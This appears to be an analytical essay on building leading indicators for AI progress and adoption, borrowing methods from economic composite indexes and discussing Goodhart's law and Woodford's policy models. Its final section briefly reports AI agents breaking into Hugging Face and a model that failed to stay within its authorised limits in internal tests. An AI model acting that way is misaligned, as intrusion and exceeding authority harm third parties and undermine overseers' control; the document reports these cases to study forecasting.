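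Epoch's April 2026 comparison of eight curves was a proper out-of-sample test, but it compared only trend shapes. It therefore gives anyone building an indicator a benchmark to beat and provides no evidence for any leading indicator. The successful extrapolation from Llama 3 models to GPT-4.5 used an indicator, but it covered only one later model.

The dates on which the Epoch Capabilities Index passed each multiple of five give a rough idea of how hard the trend is to beat. Suppose a forecaster had always assumed that the next five points would take as long as the last five:

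| Level | Predicted gap (months) | Actual gap (months) | Miss (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 late |
| 145 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 0.7 late |
| 150 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.2 early |
| 155 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 0.4 late |
| 160 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 late |

The average miss is 0.4 months, or about twelve days. The test slightly overstates the method's accuracy because it uses scores recalculated in September 2026. It also covers a period with no sudden change of pace.

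For deployment, the best-tested indicator is firms' own expectations in the Census Bureau's survey. These were more accurate than a no-change forecast on four of five dates, but it is less clear whether they were more accurate than a forecast based on the trend. Around the end of 2025, about 18% of firms used AI and 22% expected to within six months. The actual share six months later was 21.7%. Under the old survey question, use had been growing by 4.4 percentage points a year. Adding half of that to 18% gives a trend forecast of 20.2%, which is less accurate than the firms' expectations. But the new question also raised the measured share about 1.8-fold. If it raised growth by the same factor, the trend forecast becomes 22%, the same as the firms' expectations. The change of wording therefore makes it impossible to say which forecast was better.

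### What a handful of past shifts can establish

Shifts are so rare that even a perfect record may be weak evidence that an indicator gives advance warning. The capability target accepts signals from 3 to 12 months before a shift, so a single shift can account for ten months that should have a signal. The 12 such months in the invented record could therefore come from little more than one shift, and its 60 rows make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

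An indicator can also easily catch a shift by accident if one signal anywhere in the window counts as a success. An indicator that signals at random in 12.5% of months has a 74% chance of signalling at least once in ten months. Real signals tend to come in runs, which lowers that figure, so the table below assumes that a useless indicator has a 40% chance of catching each shift. The last column gives the lowest true success rate that would produce a perfect record at least 5% of the time.

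| Shifts, all caught | Chance for one useless indicator | Chance that at least one of 15 useless indicators does it | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | over 99% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 1% | 14% | 55% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 2% | 65% |

The third column assumes that the fifteen indicators succeed or fail independently. A builder who tries fifteen candidates and keeps one that caught all of the last three shifts has learned very little. Catching seven out of seven shifts would be good evidence, but AI capability has had at most one past change of pace to test on.

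Builders can get more cases by pooling data across countries, industries or benchmarks. Aldasoro and colleagues used data from up to 42 countries and territories, and still had at most 30 banking crises. When they compared four indicators on the same data, the number fell to 19, and 12 of those were part of the global financial crisis that began in 2007, so they were not separate tests. Pooling AI benchmarks has the same weakness, because one new model can raise the scores on all of them at once. Adoption in different industries or countries probably gives more independent cases, because a bank and a building firm take up AI for different reasons.

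A few cases are more useful for rejecting an indicator than for confirming one. A single clear exception is enough to refute the claim that faster growth in training compute must come before faster progress. The acceleration in progress that Epoch dates to 2024 looks like such an exception, because the compute used to train the best models had been growing slowly beforehand. It does not refute the weaker claim that faster compute growth usually comes first, which would take many more shifts in the rate of progress to test.

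## Combining indicators into one index

Candidate indicators that pass those tests still come in different units, such as megawatts, vacancies and percentages of firms, and some fluctuate far more than others. The Conference Board publishes the full calculation that combines the ten components of its Leading Economic Index into one number, and someone building an AI index can copy that calculation in a spreadsheet.

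### The Conference Board's calculation

The Board first turns each component into a monthly change. For most of them it uses a symmetric percentage change:

xₜ = 200(Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁) / (Xₜ + Xₜ₋₁)

With ordinary percentages, a series that goes from 100 to 110 and back rises by 10% and then falls by 9.1%. The symmetric formula divides the change by the average of the two values, so it gives +9.5% and −9.5%. If a component is already a percentage, the Board just subtracts the previous value from the current one. For a few components, including the interest rate spread, it uses the level instead of the change.

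Share prices can easily move by 5% in a month, while the factory working week rarely moves by more than 1%. A plain average of the changes would mostly follow share prices. The Board therefore gives volatile components smaller weights:

weight of component i = (1/vᵢ) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₙ)

where v is the standard deviation of a component's monthly changes. It multiplies each change by its weight and adds up the results. In the example in The Conference Board's *Updating the Composite Indexes*, weekly hours fall from 41.8 in March to 41.4 in April, a symmetric change of −0.96%. Hours have a weight of 0.278, so they take 0.27 points off the index's growth. All the components together come to +0.09.

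The Board then adjusts the trend so that, over the long run, the leading index grows as fast as its index of current activity. To do this, it adds the difference between their average monthly growth rates to each month's growth. In the example the difference is −0.0321, which leaves growth of 0.06%. This constant doesn't change when the index speeds up or slows down, but it can determine whether a weak month counts as a rise or a fall.

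Finally, the Board turns growth (g) back into a level:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁ × (200 + gₜ) / (200 − gₜ)

The index rises from 105.2 in March to 105.26 in April, which the Board publishes as 105.3. The Board starts the series at 100 in January 1959, then rescales the whole history so that 2016 averages 100.

Each month the Board recalculates the latest figure and the six before it, using fixed weights. It corrects older data once a year, usually in January, when it also updates the weights and recomputes the entire history. Even the monthly recalculations can noticeably change recent figures. In December 2025, The Conference Board (2025) put the index's August fall at 0.3%, after first reporting 0.5%.

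### An invented AI index

The same steps work for an index of AI deployment. The four series and all the numbers here are invented.

| Series | Standard deviation of monthly changes | Weight | Change this month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity under construction | 2 | 0.267 | +3 | +0.80 |
| Sales vacancies at AI companies | 4 | 0.133 | −2 | −0.27 |
| Orders for AI chips | 8 | 0.067 | +10 | +0.67 |
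| Firms' plans to use AI | 1 | 0.533 | +0.5 | +0.27 |
| **Index** | | **1** | | **+1.47** |

If the trend adjustment is −0.3, the index grows by 1.17% and goes from 100 to about 101.2.

Firms' plans have more than half the weight, but they change so little that all four series have the same influence on the index in a typical month. Each series' weight multiplied by its standard deviation is 0.533.

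This weighting doesn't use the target series, so a component that predicts deployment well gets no more influence than one that predicts it badly. That is mostly an advantage in a field with almost no past shifts to learn from, because the builder can't fit the weights to a few chance matches.

The weighting also gives more weight to a steadier series, even if it is steady only because of how it is reported. Suppose the chip suppliers start spreading large orders over many months in their reports, and the standard deviation of the third series falls from 8 to 2. Its weight then rises from 0.067 to 0.222, and the others fall to 0.222, 0.111 and 0.444. In an ordinary month the third series still has the same influence as each of the others, but each point of change in it now counts more than three times as much as before. If the suppliers then report one jump of 10, and the other changes are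 the same as in the table, the index rises by 2.89 points instead of 1.47.

The smoothing also delays the series. If the true monthly changes are independent of each other, the suppliers would have to average about 16 months of them to cut the standard deviation to a quarter of its original size. Changes would then appear in the index seven or eight months late on average, a delay longer than the shortest useful warning time for the deployment target.

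The weight rises sooner when the standard deviation is calculated over a shorter history. A year of smooth reports barely changes a standard deviation calculated over several decades, but it can greatly change one calculated over three years, which is the whole record for many AI series.

### Missing months, quarterly figures and double counting

AI data will often arrive late. When a component of its index is missing, the Conference Board can leave it out and rescale the other weights to add up to 1, or estimate the missing figure from the component's own past values. It estimated building permits this way in September 2025, when the Census Bureau had not yet published them.

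The choice can matter a great deal. If the builder leaves firms' plans out of the invented index, the other three weights more than double and the index rises by 2.57 points. If the builder fills the gap with an estimate of +0.4, the index rises by 1.41, close to the true figure. Such an estimate contains no new information, but it keeps the weights of the other components from increasing.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes a composite leading indicator for many of its members. According to *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators* (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012), the OECD calculates the indicator once at least 60% of its components are available, so an indicator with four components needs at least three.

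For components that come out quarterly, the OECD draws a straight line between the quarterly values and takes the monthly values from it. This has two side effects. The value for April depends on the figure for June, so a test that uses it in April is using information from the future. The line is also smoother than the real series. If the true monthly changes are independent, interpolating between end-of-quarter values cuts their standard deviation by about 42%. For the sales vacancies in the example, it would fall from 4 to 2.3, and their weight would rise from 0.133 to 0.210 only because they were measured less often.

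Double counting is easy to miss. When a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips, the purchase appears in the chip maker's orders and later in the cloud company's capital spending. A subscription to an AI product is revenue for the company that sells it. That company may pass much of the money to a cloud company, which also records it as revenue. An index that includes all these figures can count the same spending several times, even though the figures look like independent evidence.

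Inverse-volatility weights don't correct for overlap between components. Suppose an index has four components, each with a standard deviation of 1 after weighting. Two follow the same purchases exactly, and the other two move independently. The identical pair has a combined standard deviation of 2, and so a variance of 4, while the other two components add a variance of 1 each. The pair therefore accounts for two thirds of the index's variance, though it makes up only half of the components. The simplest remedy is to keep only one of the pair, or to average them first and treat the result as a single component.

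### How the OECD combines its indicators

The OECD removes more from each series before combining it. Its filter takes out the long-term trend, defined as anything slower than a ten-year cycle, and noise that lasts less than a year. The OECD then subtracts the average, divides by the mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the average) and gives all the components equal weight. Dividing by the deviation has much the same effect as the Board's weights, but it gives slightly more influence to a series that usually changes little and occasionally jumps, as many AI series do when an important model comes out.

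The OECD also aligns the components' lead times. If one series usually leads by twelve months and another by six, the OECD delays the first by six months so that their turning points coincide. This makes the index's turning points sharper but halves the first series' lead. The OECD aims for an average lead of six to nine months.

In its favour, the method has few parameters to tune to past data. Gyomai (2009), in *OECD Composite Leading Indicators*, describes it as "robust, non-parametric, non-optimizing". The main drawback is the filter, which needs data from before and after a month to separate trend from cycle, so values for the most recent months keep changing as new data arrive. The OECD lists smoothing and removing the trend as the largest sources of revisions. *Cycle Extraction* reports other criticisms of the filter, including that it can create cycles that aren't in the data. In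 tests on seven large economies, *OECD Composite Leading Indicators for G7 Countries* found that a method using several series at once did substantially better.

For AI the problem is more basic. Few AI series go back ten years, so nobody can separate their trend from a ten-year cycle.

### A model with one hidden factor

Stock and Watson's 1989 model starts from a different idea. It assumes that the available series are all imperfect measures of one thing that nobody can observe directly, the general state of the economy. In a simplified form, each series follows

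Δxᵢₜ = mᵢ + γᵢΔCₜ + uᵢₜ

where Δ means the monthly change, C is the hidden state, m is the series' average growth and γ is how strongly the series responds to C. The last term, u, covers everything peculiar to that series, such as a strike or a measurement error. The model assumes that these peculiar movements are unrelated to one another, so whatever the series have in common must come from C. A statistical procedure called the Kalman filter then estimates C month by month.

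A series gets a large weight if it responds strongly to the common factor and has little noise of its own. *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators* estimated the model on four measures of current activity from 1959 to 1987. If we ignore the model's lags and put industrial production and personal income on the same scale, the estimates imply a weight of roughly one half for industrial production and about 14% for personal income. Inverse-volatility weighting would have given them equal influence.

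The more elaborate method made little difference to the result. Growth in the estimated factor had a correlation of 0.95 with growth in the official index. Stock and Watson (1988), in *A Probability Model of The Coincident Economic Indicators*, took this as a formal justification for the traditional method.

For the leading index, they forecast how much C would grow over the next six months. They cut about 280 candidate series to 55, then chose seven of those. More than 200 million sets of seven can be drawn from 55 series, so some were bound to fit well by luck. To measure this risk, they ran their selection procedure on 50 series of random numbers. The model explained 16% of the variation in later growth when it used only the economy's past. Adding the selected random series raised that share to 23% in one trial and 27% in the other.

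In a real test, the index forecast growth well until September 1990 but missed the sharp downturn that began in October. Stock and Watson (1993), in *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, attributed the miss to the choice of indicators, not the structure of the model. Of the 45 indicators they examined, only a few had clearly signaled the downturn, including building permits, consumer expectations and share prices. A better way of combining the components could not have made up for leaving those out.

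| Method | Weights | In its favour | Against it for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference Board | Inverse of each component's volatility | Anyone can recalculate it, and it needs little data | Rewards smoothed series and ignores double counting |
| OECD | Equal, after removing trend and noise | Few parameters to tune, and aligned lead times | Needs long records, and recent values change |
| Stock and Watson | Estimated from what the components have in common | Copes with late and revised data, and can give probabilities | Needs long records, and takes any shared movement for the hidden factor |

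The hidden-factor model has a clear advantage where people may manage the data. A smoothed series will usually follow the others less closely, so the model tends to give it less weight. But if several companies promote their figures at the same time, or two components count the same money, the model may treat the resulting shared movement as the common factor. The model also had 29 years of monthly data, while an AI index with four years has 48 observations, so the Board's method is the most sensible starting point.

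### How widespread a change is

An index can fall because one component collapsed or because most of them weakened a little. A **diffusion index** tells these apart by counting components and ignoring the size of their changes:

diffusion index = 100 × (number rising + half the number unchanged) / total number

In the invented AI index, three of the four series rose, so it is 75. In October 2026, when the Leading Economic Index fell by 0.3%, RTTNews named four components that had pulled it down. If the other six all rose, the diffusion index for that month was 60 even though the composite fell. (The term has another meaning in more recent work such as *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, which summarises many predictors with a handful of estimated factors.)

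Nearly all AI series rise nearly all the time, so a diffusion index that counts rising components would usually be close to 100 and useless for forecasting. Counting the components that are growing faster than their own earlier trend is more useful. If the usual monthly changes in the example were 2, 1, 5 and 0.6, only construction and chip orders would be above trend, and the index would be 50.

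The Conference Board combines this measure with the size of the fall in a rule it calls the "3Ds", for duration, depth and diffusion. The rule signals a recession when both of these conditions hold:

- the diffusion index over six months is 50 or lower
- the composite index has fallen over the same six months at an annual rate of more than about 4.3%

The second condition covers both duration and depth, so the three Ds make only two tests. The annual rate is (1 + six-month growth)² − 1. In two releases, from 2023 and 2024, the Board gave the threshold without saying that the rate is annual. If the threshold applied to the plain six-month change, neither of the falls reported in those releases would have been deep enough for the signal that the Board announced.

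### The recession signal of 2022 to 2024

The Leading Economic Index began a long decline around spring 2022. In September 2023, The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* (2023) reported that the recession signal was still on and forecast a "brief but mild contraction", with growth slowing to 0.8% in 2024. The signal was on again a year later. The table shows whether the six-month falls in the Board's releases met the depth condition.

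| Six months to | Fall in the index | Annual rate | Threshold in that release | Deep enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 3.9% | −7.6% | −4.2% | Yes |
| August 2023 | 3.8% | −7.5% | −4.2% | Yes |
| March 2024 | 2.2% | −4.4% | −4.4% | Too close to tell from rounded figures |
| September 2024 | 2.6% | −5.1% | −4.4% | Yes |
| March 2025 | 1.3% | −2.6% | −4.3% | No |
| September 2025 | 2.1% | −4.2% | −4.3% | No, but only just |

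The predicted contraction did not happen. The Board's index of current activity, which combines payrolls, incomes, sales and industrial production, stood at 110.6 in August 2023. It was first reported at 112.9 for September 2024 and 115.1 for September 2025. The leading index usually turns about seven months before the economy does, but even with a warning period of twelve months, the August 2023 signal was a false alarm.

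Nearly all the months with a signal belong to one long decline, so counting each as a separate failure would be wrong. But the episode is still serious evidence against the rule, because the fall was deep, widespread and long, and those are the criteria the rule uses.

The index's heavy dependence on manufacturing may be part of the explanation. Four of its ten components measure factory hours or new orders, and in 2024 The Conference Board named weak factory orders as a major drag during a worldwide manufacturing slump. This explanation fits September 2024, when industrial production fell while payrolls, incomes and sales rose. It fits August 2023 less well, because industrial production was then among the strongest parts of the index of current activity.

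The interest rate spread may also have kept the index falling. Long-term rates were below short-term ones, and the Board counts the level of the spread, so a negative spread lowers the index every month even if it gets no worse. For example, a spread of −1 percentage point with a weight of 0.1 would take 0.6 points off the index in six months, more than a quarter of the fall needed to meet the depth condition. A builder who uses levels for some components should check how much of a decline comes from components that have not worsened.

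Consumers' gloomy expectations also pulled the index down, as did building permits in 2024. But both indicators were among the few that warned of the 1990 downturn, when most others failed, which is a reason for the Board to keep them. Someone who had revised the index after each episode would have added them after 1990 and removed them after the more recent one.

The Board also adjusted its threshold between −4.2% and −4.4% over these releases. The fall to March 2024 meets the −4.2% threshold but may miss the −4.4% one.

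### When separate indicators are better than one number

Averaging works best when the components are imperfect measures of the same thing. Capacity and demand for AI are different things, and the smaller of the two limits actual use. If they start out equal and both grow by 8%, use can grow by 8%. If capacity instead grows by 16% and demand doesn't grow at all, the average is still 8%, but we wouldn't expect use to rise. Readers therefore need to see the two figures separately.

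The same is true when lead times differ as widely as those of data-centre spending and firms' plans. If spending falls while plans rise, an average of the two may hardly change, although together they could mean faster adoption this year and a shortage of capacity later. The OECD's method of delaying the earlier series would help only if the lead times were known, and nobody has measured them for AI.

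Economists also look at separate series when they judge the US economy. The committee that dates recessions for the National Bureau of Economic Research avoids fixed numerical rules, as Stock and Watson note. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) plots side by side the series that the committee follows. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, but employment lagged well behind output, and consumption had been almost flat for two months. An average would have shown moderate growth and hidden these differences.

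Readers of a table can pick whichever row supports what they already believe, so each row needs its own threshold and warning period, fixed in advance.

For AI capability, a table with such rules is the better choice for now, because a composite could be tested on at most one past shift. For deployment, a builder could combine sales vacancies, firms' plans and other signs of demand into one small index, build another for capacity, and publish the two side by side.

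## When decision-makers act on the warning

The tests described so far assume that nobody acts on the forecast. Once a central bank, a government or an AI company starts to act on an indicator, the indicator's forecasting record can get worse even though it measures the same thing as accurately as before.

Central banks ran into this problem in the 1970s. Many of them hoped to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. They could measure that amount in several ways, depending on which bank deposits they counted, and each country tended to pick the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these links between money and income had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year,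 he remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short account of the episode, he calls the remark a throwaway line based on limited observation.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern describes a measure that fails because people work to improve their scores. In Goodhart's version, the relationship between the measure and something else breaks down, which can happen while the measure stays accurate. In an unheated house, for example, an outdoor thermometer predicts the indoor temperature quite well. After someone installs a good thermostat, the outdoor thermometer is still accurate but no longer predicts the indoor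 temperature, because the heating comes on whenever the weather turns cold.

### How American money measures stopped predicting

The United States had a similar experience. Hoenig (1998), a speech by the central banker Thomas Hoenig, describes the relationships between inflation and the two main American measures of money, M1 and M2, as generally stable before the mid-1970s. M1 was then roughly cash and checking accounts, and M2 added savings deposits and similar assets. In 1993 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that the historical links from money to income and prices had largely broken down. The Fed had downgraded M2 as an indicator and had found no single variable to replace it.

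Jeffrey Fuhrer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examined the proposed replacements that year and found none reliable. One candidate was an index of commodity prices other than oil. Between about 1982 and 1992, its three-month changes had a correlation of only 0.024 with three-month changes in consumer prices.

One explanation for why the money measures failed is financial innovation. If a family moves $10,000 from a savings account into a bond fund, M2 falls by $10,000 even if the family spends as much as before. Hoenig counts the money measures among the indicators that became less reliable because of changes in financial markets and the economy. The other explanation is that central banks had started to use these measures for control.

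It is hard to say how much each contributed, because both happened in the same years and one can cause the other. When a central bank limits one kind of deposit, for example, commercial banks have a reason to invent another kind that the limit doesn't cover.

Goodhart thought the money measures that central banks targeted had become the worst ones, which suggests that policy use did some of the damage. Innovation and the oil shock of 1973–74 affected all the money measures in a country, so they alone shouldn't have made the target do worse than the others. Central banks had picked the measures with the best past records, and some of those records were probably lucky, so some decline was likely anyway. But the end of a lucky run should only make a measure ordinary. Goodhart's impression is too rough to show how much of the damage came from policy use.

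### A useful indicator that predicts nothing

An indicator can lose all its predictive power even if nobody manipulates it and financial markets stay the same. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, shows this with a one-line model:

outcome = s + u + e

The outcome is inflation, measured from its desired level. The indicator s tracks the inflationary pressure already present, u is the effect of the central bank's policy, and e is noise that nobody can forecast. The bank sees s before it chooses u. It wants inflation to vary as little as possible, so its best policy is u = −s, which leaves

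outcome = s − s + e = e

An economist who now tests whether s predicts inflation will find that it doesn't. If the economist therefore tells the bank to stop watching s, the bank will no longer offset the pressure and inflation will become more variable.

Most responses are only partial. Suppose u = −ks, where k is the share of the pressure that the bank offsets, and suppose that s and e are independent and each have a variance of 1. The outcome is then (1 − k)s + e, and the indicator explains this share of its variation:

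share explained = (1 − k)² / ((1 − k)² + 1)

The last column of the table shows a forecaster's average squared error divided by the error of always forecasting the average. This forecaster learned the relationship before the bank began to respond and still expects the outcome to equal s.

| Share of pressure offset (k) | Share of variation explained | Variance of the outcome | Relative error of the old forecasting rule |
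|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 2.0 |

As policymakers respond better to the indicator, the outcome varies less and the indicator predicts it less accurately. When they respond fully, the old forecasting rule does twice as badly as a forecast that ignores the indicator.

The American interest rate spread has a history somewhat like this. Stock and Watson's forecasts of output from the spread beat their benchmark before 1985 and did much worse than it afterwards. Woodford cites the economist Marvin Goodfriend, who argued in 1993 that an interest rate spread had largely guided Fed policy for at least the previous decade. But in the model, part of the deterioration comes from larger errors by people who use the indicator, whereas the spread's forecasts fell behind the benchmark mainly because output became easier to forecast without the spread.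 Better policy may have helped to steady output, but a run of smaller shocks could also have done so.

A test that shows no predictive power may support carrying on with the current policy, but Woodford thinks this advice is nearly useless unless someone has worked out what that policy is. Even the bank may not know exactly how it has been responding, particularly when its board members change. If it starts to respond to a new indicator, its best response to the old one may change too.

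If the bank always offsets the same share of s, then s and u move together perfectly, and no regression can separate their effects, however much data there is. The analyst needs some months in which the bank responded differently for unrelated reasons, or an independent estimate of the policy's effect. The analyst can then subtract that effect from the outcome, which leaves s + e, and the indicator again explains 50% of the variation.

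The model assumes that the bank knows how strongly its policy works, that this strength doesn't depend on s, and that policy affects neither s nor e. The last assumption often fails, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Robert Lucas based a 1976 criticism of economic models on this problem, now called the **Lucas critique**. A relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, so it can't by itself show what the new policy would do. Goodhart writes that his own law captures the core of this critique but is rather more general. A relationship can also collapse without any such change in behaviour, as in the thermostat example, where the weather doesn't respond to the heating.

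### When the forecaster allows for the response

Woodford's second case adds a forecaster who does respond. The bank can no longer see s, but a private forecaster can, and publishes a forecast f of the outcome. The bank sets its policy by the rule u = −λf, where λ is the strength of its response. The forecaster knows this rule and takes it into account:

f = s − λf, so f = s / (1 + λ)

The bank still wants u = −s. If it knows that the forecaster publishes a fraction a of s, it can recover s by dividing f by a, so its best choice is λ = 1/a. But the forecaster's best choice is a = 1/(1 + λ), so 1/a = 1 + λ. Both choices can be best at once only if λ = 1 + λ, which is impossible.

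Suppose that inflation would be 6 points too high without any response. The table leaves out the noise.

| Bank's response (λ) | Forecast | Effect of policy | Outcome | Response the bank would now prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

In each row the forecast is correct, so the forecaster is satisfied, but the bank is not, because some inflation remains that it could have prevented. When the bank responds more strongly, the forecaster lowers the forecast, and some preventable inflation again remains. If the bank succeeded completely, the correct forecast would always be zero, which would give the bank nothing to act on.

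With a very strong response (λ = 99), the forecast is 0.06 and inflation ends up only 0.06 points too high. But if the forecaster mistakenly publishes 0.16, policy changes by another 9.9 points. Woodford points out that this gives the forecaster extreme power over the economy, and that the bank would have to trust the forecaster never to use it.

The result assumes that the forecaster cares only about accuracy and publishes honestly, and that the bank learns about s only through the forecast. It also assumes that both sides use simple proportional rules and that each takes the other's rule as given.

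A similar paradox in finance holds that nobody can profit from private information, because trading on it reveals it in the market price. Economists usually resolve this paradox by assuming that prices reveal the information only partly. Woodford doesn't think this solution works for forecasts, because forecasters can use what they know only by publishing it, and a bank that responds to forecasts must be able to read them.

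The assumption that the forecaster and the decision-maker are separate is easier to drop. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* describes how central banks in Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand make projections that already include how they intend to set interest rates. Policymakers there also have the forecasters' data, so they don't need to work backwards from a published number.

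An outside forecaster can avoid the paradox by predicting what would happen if the bank did nothing. The forecast is then s, the bank responds with λ = 1, and neither the forecaster nor the bank has a reason to change. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this general kind for AI, with separate answers for different policies or levels of investment. But if the bank responds, nobody can check the forecast directly, because its condition was never met.

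### Indicators of causes and indicators of expectations

In the second case, s and f are perfectly correlated, so they would perform equally well in any forecasting test. But a bank that sees s can offset the pressure completely, which it couldn't do if it saw only f.

Woodford concludes that it matters a great deal why an indicator predicts. Some indicators measure a cause of inflation or respond to one directly, whether or not anyone has noticed the danger. Others, such as bond yields and many commodity prices, depend on what people expect. Many supporters of the newer indicators preferred the second kind, because financial markets react before consumer prices do. Woodford trusts expectation-based indicators less as a guide to policy, because people who expect the central bank to stop inflation won't expect inflation, and the indicator will stay low even though the underlying pressure remains.

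Fuhrer describes how this works for bonds. An investor can hold one ten-year bond or a succession of short-term ones, so the yield on the long bond depends on where investors expect short-term rates to go. Those rates depend on how the central bank reacts to inflation and output. If the bank starts reacting differently, the same yield can mean something different.

Acting on an indicator of expectations can also create a loop. In Woodford's deliberately absurd example, the Fed would raise its interest rate whenever Treasury bill yields rose, because those yields help to predict inflation. But each increase would push the yields up further, which would call for another increase.

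The loop can be much less obvious. In another of his models, the demand for money varies in ways the central bank can't observe. When it rises, short-term interest rates temporarily rise above long-term ones. The bank treats this gap as a sign that people need more money and permanently increases the supply. A moderate response makes both prices and output steadier. If the response is too strong, however, a rumour can be enough to start an inflation:

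1. People begin to expect inflation for no good reason.
2. Short-term rates rise, and because people expect them to come down later, they rise above long-term rates.
3. The bank mistakes the gap for a higher demand for money and increases the supply.
4. Prices rise, as people expected.

This becomes possible when the strength of the response exceeds 2(1 + γ), where γ is how strongly the demand for money reacts to interest rates. In Woodford's worked example, γ is 1, so the threshold is 4, and he shows this kind of inflation at a strength of 10.

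If the bank responds to output instead, it can respond as strongly as it likes without making rumours self-fulfilling. In this model, output differs from its normal level when demand differs from what firms expected when they set their prices, so it reflects the disturbance itself. With the money supply held constant, output and the gap between interest rates always move together, so a forecasting test could not show which was safer to act on.

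Even indicators that measure a cause can fail. The money supply is supposed to cause inflation, and the money measures failed anyway. Woodford doesn't recommend any particular indicator. He thinks the choice requires a **structural model**, one whose equations would still hold after the policy changed, and economists disagree about which models meet that standard. He sees merit in the economist Bennett McCallum's practice of testing a policy rule in several models to find out which assumptions matter. AI forecasters have no established structural model, but they can still write down two or three accounts of how an indicator works and check whether, under each, it would still predict well after decision-makers acted on it.

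Some of the candidate AI indicators fit the distinction fairly well. Chips installed in data centres make more computing possible, while hiring plans for sales staff reflect what companies expect to sell. Suppose a government announced that it would restrict AI products whenever sales vacancies passed a certain number. Companies would take the restriction into account and plan fewer hires, even if their products were as useful as before. A rule based on installed chips might also lead companies to buy fewer chips, but each chip would still provide as much computing.

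### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

Decision-makers can also make a forecast come true by acting on it. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast the number of transistors on a computer chip was growing. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped firms, investors and governments coordinate their research and investment years ahead. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match the predicted rate.

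In Woodford's first model, this changes the sign of the response. If the response is u = +ks, the outcome becomes (1 + k)s + e, and the indicator's record improves because people follow it. When s and e have equal variances, the share of variation the indicator explains rises from 50% without a response to 69% at k = 0.5 and 80% at k = 1.

Even a meaningless indicator can gain predictive power in this way. Suppose s has no connection with the outcome, but investors believe in it and act with k = 1. The outcome is then s + e, and s explains half of its variation. The indicator would pass every test in the earlier sections for as long as investors kept believing in it.

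Sarma and colleagues think optimistic AI forecasts may speed up development by attracting money and researchers. Pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment, and may also prompt regulation that changes its course in ways nobody intended. The strength of these effects is hard to measure because a promising research result can raise both forecasts and investment without one causing the other. Someone building an indicator can look for a similar case where few people knew of the forecast. If the indicator predicts equally well there, its record probably doesn't depend on people acting on it.

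### The AI pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some AI training in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

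In internal tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October but shelved the release, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

The tests gave a warning about GPT-6.1 Astra, and October passed without any harm from its public use. The public couldn't use the model, so the absence of harm is no evidence against the warning. But a later review that simply compared warnings with outcomes would count the case as a false alarm. A company that counted several such cases this way might decide that its tests were too sensitive and relax them, which is the same mistake as telling Woodford's bank to stop watching s.

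The forecast of an October release, by contrast, was wrong. A firm that had planned to use the model in October needed to know that, so an index that predicts release dates should count the error in full. For the capability target set out earlier, which uses only released models, shelving a model can also hide an advance that has already happened. An indicator that correctly signalled faster progress inside OpenAI could then be scored as a false alarm because no released model showed that progress.

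Short pauses can matter too if forecasts are precise. The simple rule for predicting the next five-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index missed by about twelve days on average. If a two-week pause delayed the next record by the same amount, it would more than double a typical miss.

Forecasters can also excuse any failed prediction by claiming that decision-makers acted on the warning. A company whose model is late or too expensive to run may prefer to call the delay a safety decision. To tell whether it was one, a reviewer needs a dated record that the company kept before anyone knew the outcome.

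| What to record | When | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Release plan, and expected harm if nobody intervenes | Before the test | What would probably have happened without a response |
| Test result, and the level that counts as a warning | On the day of the test | Whether the warning came before the decision |
| Decision, with all the reasons for it | On the day of the decision | Whether the company acted on the warning or for other reasons |
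| Warnings that led to no action, and actions without a warning | Each time | How events turn out when nobody responds |
| Later tests of the shelved model | After the decision | Whether the dangerous behaviour was real and repeatable |

An AI company that shelves a model because of a warning can keep it and test it again in a closed environment, whereas economists can't rerun a year without the central bank's response. If the model repeatedly exceeds its authority in the closed environment, that supports the original warning. If the original behaviour came from a faulty test, the company can discover this and record a false alarm. But a closed test may differ from public use, where many more people would give the model more kinds of task.

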